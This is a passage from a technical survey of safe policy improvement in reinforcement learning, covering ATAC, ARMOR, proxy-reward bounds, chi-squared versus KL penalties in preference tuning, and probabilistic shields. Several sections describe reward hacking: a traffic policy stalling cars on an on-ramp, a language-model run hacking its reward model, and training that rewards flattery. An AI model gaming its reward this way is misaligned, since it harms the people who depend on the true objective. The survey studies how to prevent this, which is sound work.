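$$\rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \rho(\bar\pi, M^*) \;\le\; O\!\left( \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \frac{\beta V_{\max}^2\, d}{(1-\gamma)\, n} \right) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} .$$

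The symbol $O$ omits constant factors. The complexity $d$ is $\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)$ when both classes are finite, with a corresponding measure for infinite classes. The last term accounts for the error from solving the game only approximately.

The bound doesn't include the number of states or the count of any single state-action pair, which is a large advantage over SPIBB's bound. The second part of the error explains the range in the table. It grows with $\beta$, so the guarantee remains useful only if $\beta$ grows more slowly than the number of records, $n$. The theorem about competing with other policies meets this condition by setting $\beta$ in proportion to $n^{2/3}$. Its error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the data.

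For neural networks, the bound depends on the complexity of the set of possible networks instead of the number of states. The network in the helicopter experiments has about 8,800 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 195,000. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and the hidden constants set to 1, reducing the first part of the error to 0.1 in units of $V_{\max}$ would take about 8 billion records. Finer measures of complexity may reduce this number, but for a typical network and dataset, a user can't use this bound to choose a useful tolerated loss.

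The optimisation term is also hard to control. In every round, the theoretical algorithm finds the best critic and updates the actor with a method that has a proven bound on its regret. After the last round, it picks one of its past policies at random for each episode. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably time- and memory-efficient update of this kind only for linear functions and a particular type of policy. Their practical version trains two critic networks and an actor network by gradient descent, with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller for the actor so that the critics stay close to their best response to it. The theorem does not cover this version, which also keeps the last actor instead of a mixture of past policies.

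### ATAC on the D4RL benchmark

D4RL is a collection of datasets from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Cheng and colleagues report the median over ten random seeds and also test a version of their algorithm with absolute pessimism. These are some of their results:

| Robot and source of the data | Behaviour policy | ATAC | Absolute pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
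| Hopper, medium policy | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Walker, medium policy's training data | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Hand opening a door, expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |
| Hand turning a pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
| Hand moving a ball, human | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

ATAC beat the behaviour policy on all 12 locomotion datasets. In one hopper test, it did so for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism worked only in a narrow range.

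On the eight datasets from human demonstrations or imitations of them, ATAC always did worse than the behaviour policy, usually by a wide margin. None of the other offline methods succeeded there either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class doesn't contain the behaviour policy, because people may base their actions on more than the current state, as in the earlier example of the operator with the alternating machine. If the actor cannot copy the behaviour policy, no policy is certain to score zero, and the guarantee no longer applies.

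The scores are also a poor measure of rare failures, because a median over ten seeds hides the worst runs. Cheng and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator. They suggest tuning it similarly in real use, starting at $\beta = 0$, where the method imitates the behaviour policy, and raising it in steps until performance drops. Robust improvement makes these trials less dangerous, but each one still puts a new policy into operation.

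### A baseline that did not collect the data

ATAC's guarantee compares the new policy only with the behaviour policy. A robot's dataset may come from a different task, and then the policy that collected it is not worth matching. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends relative pessimism to any baseline, called the reference policy. Its method, ARMOR, replaces the critic with a model of the environment, which turns the game into the robust regret objective with a different plausible set. This set, $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$, contains every model in a chosen class $\mathcal{M}$ whose fit to the data is within $\alpha$ of the best, so it does not need an error function for each state-action pair. The fit combines the likelihood of the recorded transitions with the squared error of the predicted rewards, and neither requires a state to repeat.

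Theorem 3 assumes that $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true environment and that $\Pi$ contains the baseline. If $\alpha$ is at least a constant times $\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the new policy performs at least as well as the baseline. The tolerated loss is zero, as it was for Petrik and colleagues, and the same two-line proof works. *ARMOR* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that this guarantee removes ATAC's error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. ATAC averages its score over the sampled states, while ARMOR computes both returns inside each model, so sampling error affects only the size of the set.

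Bhardwaj and colleagues use a row of five cells to explain how ARMOR can be safe without relevant data. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 in the leftmost cell and 1 in the rightmost. The dataset only contains moves to the left, but the baseline always goes right. Most offline methods would go left, where the data are. Under ARMOR's objective, going left is risky because in some model that fits the data, the baseline reaches a large reward on the right. In that model, the agent can avoid doing worse than the baseline only by copying it.

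By the same reasoning, ARMOR would still go right if the right side were actually worthless, and it would earn nothing even though the data show a reward of 0.1 on the left. The guarantee would still hold because the baseline would earn nothing either. A second theorem bounds the distance to the best policy, but the bound loosens as the data's coverage of the baseline decreases.

The baseline also determines whether any improvement is possible. If a policy is optimal in even one model in the set, no other policy can beat it in that model, so none has a positive guaranteed gain over it. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that ARMOR cannot improve on policies produced by ARMOR itself or by several other offline methods. In the three-action example, a user who supplied "always take C" as the baseline could get it back unchanged, because C is the best action in the estimated model.

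The proof requires solving the game exactly, and Petrik and colleagues showed that a problem of this form is NP-hard even with finitely many states. The practical version replaces the limit $\alpha$ with penalty weights and trains a single model network against the policy. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the guarantee no longer holds if training does not come close enough to the worst model.

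With an imitation of the behaviour policy as its baseline, ARMOR scored 101.4 on the medium hopper data, where ATAC scored 85.6, and 103.4 on the mixed medium and expert data, where ATAC scored 111.9. On the medium half-cheetah data, ARMOR scored 54.2 and RAMBO, another model-based method, scored 77.6. The ARMOR figures are averages over four seeds.

A second experiment tests the new part of the guarantee. The baseline imitated an expert, and the data came from worse policies or from people, so the baseline often took actions that were not in the data. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that ARMOR was no worse than the baseline on all 14 datasets and strictly better on five. They counted ARMOR as no worse if the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient test of safety because noisier measurements make it easier to pass. The policy network also learned only a correction to the baseline's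 actions, which by itself makes it easy to stay near the baseline.

### Learned world models

Recent work on safe policy improvement with neural networks has also moved away from fixed datasets. Delgrange and colleagues study online learning with a world model, a network that compresses each state into a short description and predicts rewards and next states from it. They describe two ways such a model can ruin a policy.

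The first is a version of the greedy learner's mistake. If the current policy rarely visits a region, errors there have almost no effect on the model's average loss. In their example, a rarely used action leads to a region where all rewards are negative. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, so the best policy in the model always takes that action.

The second comes from the compression. Suppose the agent reaches state $x$ with probability 0.9 and state $y$ with probability 0.1, and the network gives both the same description because they have almost the same value under the current policy. A rarely tried action earns 2 in $x$ and −20 in $y$, so always taking it gives an expected reward of $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$. But there is a 35% chance that ten recorded tries all come from $x$, and the action then appears to earn 2 every time. A method that counted records by their compressed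 description would classify this action as well known at a threshold of 10.

Delgrange and colleagues limit each update so that the ratio of new to old probability stays within a fixed range for every action:

$$2 - C \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} \;\le\; C , \qquad 1 < C < 2 .$$

With $C = 1.2$, the first update of the three-action policy could raise the probability of action C only from 0.03 to 0.036, and it would take 16 updates to get above one half. This limit does not depend on how many records there are. It helps in online learning, where new data are collected after every update and would show the action failing long before the policy relied on it, but a user with a fixed dataset gets no such correction.

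Their Theorem 1 proves that repeated updates of this kind never lower the value of the policy and converge to the optimal one. It assumes finitely many states and actions and uses the true advantage of each action, so it contains no estimation error. Further theorems show that if the world model's prediction losses under the current policy are small and the update stays within the range, a policy improvement in the model carries over to the real environment up to a controlled error. The agent can measure these losses on the data it has just collected, unlike an error function that has to hold at every state-action pair.

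The evidence for the performance of the practical algorithm, DeepSPI, is empirical. It matched or exceeded proximal policy optimisation and an earlier world-model method on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

### One large step or several small ones

In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (September 2026) asked how far a policy trained on a fixed dataset should move from the data, and in how many steps. They start from TD3+BC, a popular method that maximises the critic's value minus a penalty for the squared distance from the recorded actions. Their version trains a chain of $K$ actors. The first stays near the recorded actions, each later one stays near the actor before it, and the user deploys only the last. A total step size $T$, divided equally among the actors, sets how strongly the critic can pull the policy away from the data.

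They prove three results, all for a critic that stays fixed. Several small steps can reach policies that no single step can reach, whatever its size. For small $T$, dividing the step by $K$ also divides the leading error relative to a continuous path by $K$. The third result is the closest to a safety guarantee. If $F(\pi)$ is the objective the user cares about and the critic's version of it is off by at most $\epsilon$ on the policies in the chain, then

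$$F(\pi_K) - F(\pi_0) \;\ge\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{D_k^2}{2h_k} - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \xi_k - 2\epsilon ,$$

where $D_k$ is the distance between successive policies, $h_k$ is the size of the step and $\xi_k$ is the optimisation error. The bound puts no limit on $\epsilon$, which is the quantity a safety guarantee would have to control. In the three-action example, a critic that rates C at 0.67 when its true rate is 0.4 has an error of 0.27 on the policy that always takes C. The bound then allows a loss of up to 0.54 minus the distance term. Nadjahi and colleagues had warned that measuring change from the previous policy lets a method drift all the way to the Basic RL policy, and nothing in these results rules that out.

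The experiments cover nine D4RL locomotion datasets with four seeds each:

| Total step size $T$ | TD3+BC, mean score | Four actors, mean score | TD3+BC, scores below 20 | Four actors, scores below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 | 0% | 1.9% |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 | 27.8% | 0% |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 | 66.7% | 37.5% |

The chain makes the choice of step size matter much less, which helps a user who can't tune it by trial. But Choi and colleagues identified these ranges after seeing the results. When they kept each later actor near the first one instead of near its predecessor, the average score hardly changed, so the gain does not come from the moving reference alone. With another type of policy, longer chains collapsed on two expert datasets where a single step had done well. The percentages are based on a fixed cut-off score of 20, so they don't show how often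 a policy scored below the one that collected the data.

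## When the reward itself is wrong

Every guarantee so far applies to performance as measured by the recorded reward. The error function allows for sampling noise in that reward. More data reduce this noise but do not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. For example, a hospital may record length of stay as the reward because recovery is harder to measure.

Suppose the log in the three-action example records A and B correctly but shows C succeeding in 70% of tries, when C really succeeds in 40%. After a million visits, the baseline has tried C about 30,000 times, so the estimate of 0.70 has almost no sampling error. SPIBB then gives C all of the probability. The robust regret objective does the same, and the importance-sampling test accepts the new policy, because the objective and the test both use the same log. The true success rate falls from 0.534 to 0.4. The theorems still hold,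 because they only concern the recorded reward.

A guarantee for the true reward needs an assumption that links it to the recorded one. The simplest is that the two differ by at most $c$ at every state-action pair. The difference between two policies' returns, computed from the recorded reward, is then off by at most $2c/(1-\gamma)$. But Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that in many realistic cases the two rewards can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They assume less about the reward and compensate by limiting how far the new policy moves from the baseline.

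### A proxy that works under the baseline

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the one the designer cares about. In one of the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues study, a program controls a few cars in simulated traffic, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. This seems reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. But a policy trained on the proxy learned to stop a car indefinitely on a highway on-ramp. Traffic on the highway then flowed quickly, while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived. Higher average speed no longer meant shorter journeys because the policy did something human drivers hardly ever do.

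Under one definition, a proxy reward is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the baseline visits. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the baseline. Safe policy improvement with $\zeta = 0$ uses the same threshold, the baseline's true return.

To measure how far a policy moves, let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends at each state-action pair, and $\mu_b(s,a)$ the baseline's share. The chi-squared divergence is

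$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)} .$$

If a policy keeps half of what the baseline does and drops the rest, $\chi^2$ is 1. If it keeps only a fifth, $\chi^2$ is 4. In the three-action example, the penalty in the ATAC game was $\chi^2$ divided by $2\beta$.

### Deriving the bound

Let $Z$ be the true reward and $\tilde Z$ the proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the baseline. Their averages under the new policy, $g$ and $\tilde g$, are the true and proxy gains per step.

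The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain is $D = \tilde Z - rZ$. Under the baseline, $D$ has mean 0 and variance $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Under the new policy, its mean is $\tilde g - rg$. Subtracting the baseline's mean of zero and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\tilde g - r g = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\mu_b}} \cdot \sqrt{\mu_b}\, D \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2}\, \sqrt{1-r^2} .$$

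Solving for $g$ yields Theorem 5.1 of the paper:

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r} \Big( \tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2} \Big) .$$

With $r = 0.8$ and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 at $\chi^2 = 1$, zero at about 2.8, and −0.25 at 4. A policy that does at least as well as the baseline on the proxy is therefore not guaranteed to do so on the true reward. At $\chi^2 = 1$, that guarantee requires a proxy gain of at least 0.6.

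The factor $1/r$ makes it look as if a worse proxy gave a better guarantee. But the same inequality applied to $\tilde Z$ alone shows that $\tilde g$ can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The best possible guarantee is therefore

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-r^2}}{r}\, \sqrt{\chi^2} ,$$

which at $\chi^2 = 1$ is 0.87 for $r = 0.99$, 0.5 for $r = 0.8$ and 0.27 for $r = 0.5$.

In the three-action example with the faulty log, the correlation between the recorded and true success rates is 0.56. Converted back to success rates, the theorem gives these guarantees:

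| New policy | Gain according to the log | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | 0.157 | 32.3 | −0.181 | −0.134 |
| Always B | 0.057 | 1.7 | −0.005 | 0.066 |
| B 97%, C 3% | 0.060 | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| B 85%, C 15% | 0.072 | 1.7 | 0.021 | 0.036 |

The bound rules out C, which every earlier method would have chosen. The policy in the last row has nearly the highest guarantee available, but it still raises C's probability fivefold because a single correlation cannot be used to identify which action has the wrong reward. For the same reason, the best policy, always choosing B, has a slightly negative guarantee.

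### Limits of the theorem

The new policy can visit only state-action pairs that the baseline also visits, since $\chi^2$ is otherwise infinite. Even then, the bound may fail to certify a real improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the baseline in both rewards, but the bound is not above zero for any policy. An algorithm that maximises the bound would then be safe only because it can keep the baseline, as with the regret objective of Petrik and colleagues.

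The theorem relies on limiting changes in where the policy spends its time. The paper proves that limiting changes in action probabilities is not enough, for a wide class of penalties. In its counterexample, the baseline leaves a good state with a small probability at each step and can't return. Raising this probability from 1% to 2% hardly changes the policy's actions, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it cuts the discounted time in the good state by a third. If the proxy reward favors leaving, the gain in proxy return outweighs the tiny penalty, and the true return falls. Similarly, in a simulated diabetes task, slightly lower doses of insulin at every step push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

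### Experiments with five proxies

The practical algorithm maximises the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theorem suggests setting $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the baseline. The algorithm estimates $\chi^2$ with a second neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the baseline's. In each round it collects fresh trajectories from both policies, which requires a simulator or access to the real environment, so it is not a batch method. The theorem, however, doesn't depend on how one finds the policy.

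Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on the traffic task and four others. In the diabetes task, the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin. In a pandemic simulator, it leaves out the political cost of some restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy pays extra for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The last task trains a language model against a small reward model with 70 million parameters, and a larger one with 8 billion parameters serves as the truth. The table shows the median true reward over five runs:

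| Task | Baseline | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | $\chi^2$ penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

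"KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance in language-model training. In the language-model task, a whole answer counts as one action, so a penalty on actions is the same as a penalty on visits.

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the baseline. The $\chi^2$ penalty on visits improved on the baseline in all five tasks, though in the pandemic simulator it achieved only about a tenth of the possible gain. When a language model judged the answers, the policies with the $\chi^2$ penalty beat the baseline in 52% to 54% of comparisons. Those with the KL penalty ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs hacked the reward.

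These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, and finding it required the true reward. In the traffic task, halving the best weight left the median at −1.35 thousand, but the standard deviation across runs rose from 0.06 to 30 thousand. Halving it again lowered the median to −54 thousand.

A cautious user could set $\lambda = \tilde\sigma$, which is large enough for any positive correlation, so the exact solution could not fall below the baseline. Yet in the glucose task this setting gave a median of −113.3 thousand, far below the baseline's −72.6 thousand, which suggests that the approximations in training can break the guarantee. For example, the algorithm discards the most extreme 1% of values at each end when it estimates $\chi^2$. If the policy spent 1% of its time on behaviour 1,000 times more common than under the baseline, this would add 10 to $\chi^2$, and the trimming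 could remove all of it.

### A fixed dataset of human preferences

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model without moving too far from a reference model. The reference model plays the role of the baseline. The usual distance is the KL divergence,

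$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)} .$$

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an action becomes. In the three-action example, the KL divergence from the baseline is 3.5 for always taking C and 1.0 for always taking B. The $\chi^2$ divergences are 32.3 and 1.7, so $\chi^2$ penalizes the rarely tried action far more heavily relative to the common one. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculates the effect for very rare actions. If the baseline takes an action once in a million times, a KL limit of 1 lets the new policy take it about 9.5% of the time, while a $\chi^2$ limit of 1 allows only about 0.1%.

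*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) develops a $\chi^2$ method, χPO, for the batch setting, where the comparisons are fixed and both answers in each pair come from the reference model $\pi_b$. χPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model $\pi$ on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO raises $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_b)$ for the preferred answer relative to the other one. χPO replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_b$. The extra $z$ acts as a $\chi^2$ penalty, and the logarithm stays because the derivation requires every answer to keep a positive probability.

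This one-line change greatly reduces how much the optimal policy can raise an answer's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the probability can grow by a factor of up to about $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ under a KL penalty, but at most about $1 + R_{\max}/\beta$ under the combined penalty. When $R_{\max}/\beta = 10$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy one wants to compete with. The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_b$ over the answers that $\pi$ gives, which equals $1 + \chi^2$. With $n$ comparisons, probability at least $1-\delta$ and constants omitted, the χPO policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies for every policy $\pi$ at once

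$$\rho(\pi) - \rho(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V_{\max} e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi} L}{n}} + \beta\, C^{\pi} + \frac{V_{\max}^2 e^{4R_{\max}} L}{\beta\, n} , \qquad L = \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} .$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of language models the training can produce, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the range of rewards these models imply. The reference model has $C^\pi = 1$, so the theorem is a form of safe policy improvement, and the tolerated loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ if $\beta$ does too. Ordinary DPO lacks this protection because its guarantee depends on the most poorly covered policy in $\Pi$.

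The theorem assumes that $\Pi$ contains the best policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r^*(a)}}{e^{r^*(a)} + e^{r^*(b)}} ,$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward. This turns the theorem back into a guarantee against sampling noise. If people tend to prefer flattering answers to correct ones, $r^*$ is a reward for flattery, and χPO learns it more reliably as the comparisons accumulate. The method protects against a reward estimated from too few comparisons but not against comparisons that systematically favour the wrong answer.

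The constants are also large. People prefer the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time if $R_{\max} = 1$, and 99.3% of the time if $R_{\max} = 5$, which is more realistic when some answers are useless. Suppose a user tolerates a loss of a tenth of $R_{\max}$, with $V_{\max} = 2R_{\max}$ and the omitted constant set to 1. Keeping the first term alone within that loss requires about $22{,}000L$ comparisons when $R_{\max} = 1$ and $190$ billion $\times L$ when $R_{\max} = 5$. Huang and colleagues add that it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from data.

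### Why a KL penalty can fail completely

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error $X$. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. The paper proves that, with such an error, some policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the baseline while its true reward is no better than the baseline's.

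The construction is simple. The policy behaves like the baseline except in a tiny fraction of cases, when it gives an answer whose error exceeds some large $t$. Suppose that under the baseline the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and that the new policy gives such answers with probability $10/t$:

| Threshold $t$ | Share of extreme answers | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ |
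|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The proxy gain stays the same because the rarer answers have larger errors. The KL divergence goes to zero because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare an answer is. This can't happen with normally distributed rewards, since a policy with KL divergence $k$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2k}$ standard deviations.

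The $\chi^2$ divergence increases instead, because the earlier inequality $\tilde g \le \sqrt{\chi^2}$ holds for any proxy with finite variance under the baseline, however heavy its tail. A limit on $\chi^2$ therefore rules out this kind of failure. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the correlation $r$ is undefined and the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues no longer applies.

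Kwa and colleagues show that the problem also arises without a KL penalty, for instance when a system only gives answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, the average true reward of these answers falls back to the baseline's as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent but light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They acknowledge that the errors don't seem to be independent of the true reward in practice.

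The shape of the tail also explains why the correlation bound can be pessimistic. Suppose a language model generates several answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, where the proxy is normally distributed and $r = 0.8$. The guaranteed true gain is 0.45 standard deviations with 5 answers and −0.34 with 32. If the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal, the actual gains are 0.93 and 1.66. The guarantee is lower because the theorem must hold for every joint distribution with that correlation, including ones where the highest proxy rewards are mostly errors.

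To see which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one to score 16,000 answers from a chat model. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except that the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for the text that would score highest on the larger model. A policy that produced the best text from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, which would be a very inefficient way to exploit the model.

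This is mild evidence against the catastrophic case for these models. A light-tailed reward does not prove that the error is light-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues regard exceptions as unusual. A sample of 16,000 answers is also likely to miss any kind of answer rarer than that, and training can make such answers common. Capping the reward avoids the question, because the theorem from Kwa and colleagues requires rewards with no upper limit.

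### Whether data can establish the correlation

To use the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues, a user has to know a lower limit on $r$, the proxy's correlation with the true reward. They show that $r$ is at least $1-\epsilon$ if the proxy's mean squared error under the baseline is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance. Standard regression on enough data achieves a small error, but only if the data contain the true reward. Even with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds $0.14\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

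The user could have experts measure the true reward for a random sample of records and compare it with the logged reward. If both rewards were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 across 100 records would give a 95% lower confidence limit of about 0.73. But the errors that matter may be concentrated in rare actions. In the three-action example, a sample of 20 visits has a 54% chance of containing no C. An expert who judged A and B perfectly would then find a correlation of 1 and conclude that the log was reliable.

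Russo identifies a method that requires less knowledge of how strong the correlation is. In success conditioning, a program keeps the trajectories that ended in success and imitates their actions. Russo proves that, with unlimited data, this gives the best first-order improvement within a $\chi^2$ limit that the data determine automatically. If the program uses a proxy for success, the true one-step gain in each state is proportional to the correlation between the actions' proxy values and their true values. The new policy therefore can't do worse than the baseline if this correlation is non-negative in every state.

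The improvement, however, is very small. With the faulty log in the three-action example, success conditioning raises C's probability only from 3% to 3.9%, and the true success rate rises from 0.534 to 0.537. The correlation must also hold for long-term values in each state separately, which is harder to check than an average over all states.

One of Russo's examples shows how the correlation can turn negative. Of 100 actions, 99 have an average reward of 0.5, with outcomes mostly near 0 or 1, and one reliably earns about 0.9. Counting only rewards above a moderately high threshold as successes favours the reliable action. If the threshold is too high, this method favours the most volatile actions instead, and the new policy does worse than the baseline.

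A user who can measure the true reward for a random sample of trajectories may not need the correlation. They can hold that sample back and use its true returns in the importance-sampling test of Thomas and colleagues, which requires no assumption about the proxy. If nobody can measure the true reward, even for past cases, the data contain no evidence about $r$, and the user must choose a value for the bound by judging how well the proxy was designed.

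## Avoiding dangerous states as well as low returns: shielding and constraints

Even with a correct reward, these guarantees don't limit how often a policy reaches dangerous states, because high rewards elsewhere can offset the harm in the expected return. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 4 per trip, and a crash subtracts 100. If it crashes on 1% of trips, its expected return is $4 - 1 = 3$. A faster route has a reward of 8 per trip but leads to a crash on 5% of trips, so the expected return is also $8 - 5 = 3$. Safe policy improvement with a tolerated loss of zero permits the switch to the faster route, although it makes crashes five times as frequent. If the faster route led to a crash on 4% of trips, the switch would count as an improvement.

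A larger crash penalty makes the policy more careful, but it doesn't tighten the guarantee on crashes. The tolerated loss in most of the theorems is proportional to $V_{\max}$, the largest possible return, and a large penalty sets $V_{\max}$. A tolerated loss of $0.05V_{\max}$ then lets the crash probability rise by about five percentage points, however large the penalty is. Limiting crashes directly requires a constraint on either the actions the policy may take or a separately recorded cost.

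### Computing a shield from a dataset

A shield is a rule that blocks actions too likely to lead to danger. An early version, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a threshold. Calculating the risk requires transition probabilities, which a batch learner doesn't know. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, estimates them from the dataset and allows for estimation error.

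The user has to label the unsafe states and the target states, and to list which transitions are possible. From the counts, the method gives each possible transition an interval with the margin

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

on either side of the estimate. Here $\delta_T$ is the failure probability $\delta$ divided by the number of possible transitions. The intervals form a box-shaped plausible set, which should contain the true environment with probability at least $1-\delta$.

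The method then calculates the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state first. This probability, $V(s)$, is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. Everywhere else,

$$Q(s,a) = \min_{p} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') , \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) ,$$

where the minimum covers all distributions within the intervals. The shield allows an action only if $Q(s,a) > 1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is the risk the user accepts. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the user accepts 20%. This shield blocks the action because its worst case is 30%.

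Such a shield needs a lot of data before it allows an action that could lead directly to danger. With 50 states, four actions, four possible next states for each action and $\delta = 0.1$, it takes 121 records to bring the margin down to 0.2. At $\theta = 0.2$, the shield therefore blocks such an action if it has fewer than 121 records, even if the action never led to danger in the data.

When no action in a state passes, the practical version allows actions whose worst-case probability is within a small distance $\kappa$ of the best one. The safety theorem doesn't cover this fallback because it assumes every state has an action that passes.

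The intervals have a smaller flaw too. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin around the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues centre the interval on a smoothed estimate, which adds several imaginary records for each possible next state. This is usually cautious, because it raises the estimated probability of rare outcomes. But the inequality no longer guarantees the stated confidence, and the difference matters most when there are few real records.

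### Combining the shield with SPIBB

The shield first changes the baseline by setting the probability of each blocked action to zero and dividing the freed probability equally among the allowed actions. SPIBB then runs as usual, except that it copies the shielded baseline's probabilities for actions with few records and never chooses a blocked action.

In the three-action example, suppose that B sometimes leads to an unsafe state and the shield blocks it. Its probability of 0.37 goes in equal parts to A and C, so C rises from 0.03 to 0.215. C has only three records, so SPIBB has to copy this new probability. The success rate is then

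$$0.785 \times 0.5 + 0.215 \times 0.4 = 0.479 ,$$

compared with 0.534 for the original baseline. Avoiding B may be worth this loss, but the equal division makes the loss larger than necessary. Dividing the probability in proportion to the baseline would have raised C only to 0.048.

The combined method guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that every allowed action is safe in the true environment, meaning that after it, some policy reaches a target without danger with probability at least $1-\theta$. The method also has SPIBB's guarantee, but this now compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, so the new policy may have a lower return than the policy already in use. SPIBB's proof also assumes that its baseline collected the data, but the shielded baseline did not.

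### Why a safe choice at every step can add up to a dangerous policy

The safety guarantee covers only the safest way to continue after each action, which the policy doesn't have to follow. Suppose a task has ten stages, each with a careful action that carries no risk and a hasty one that leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.1. With $\theta = 0.2$ and accurate estimates, the shield allows the hasty action at every stage, because the risk is only 0.1 if the robot is careful from then on. A policy that always takes the hasty action enters an unsafe state with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$.

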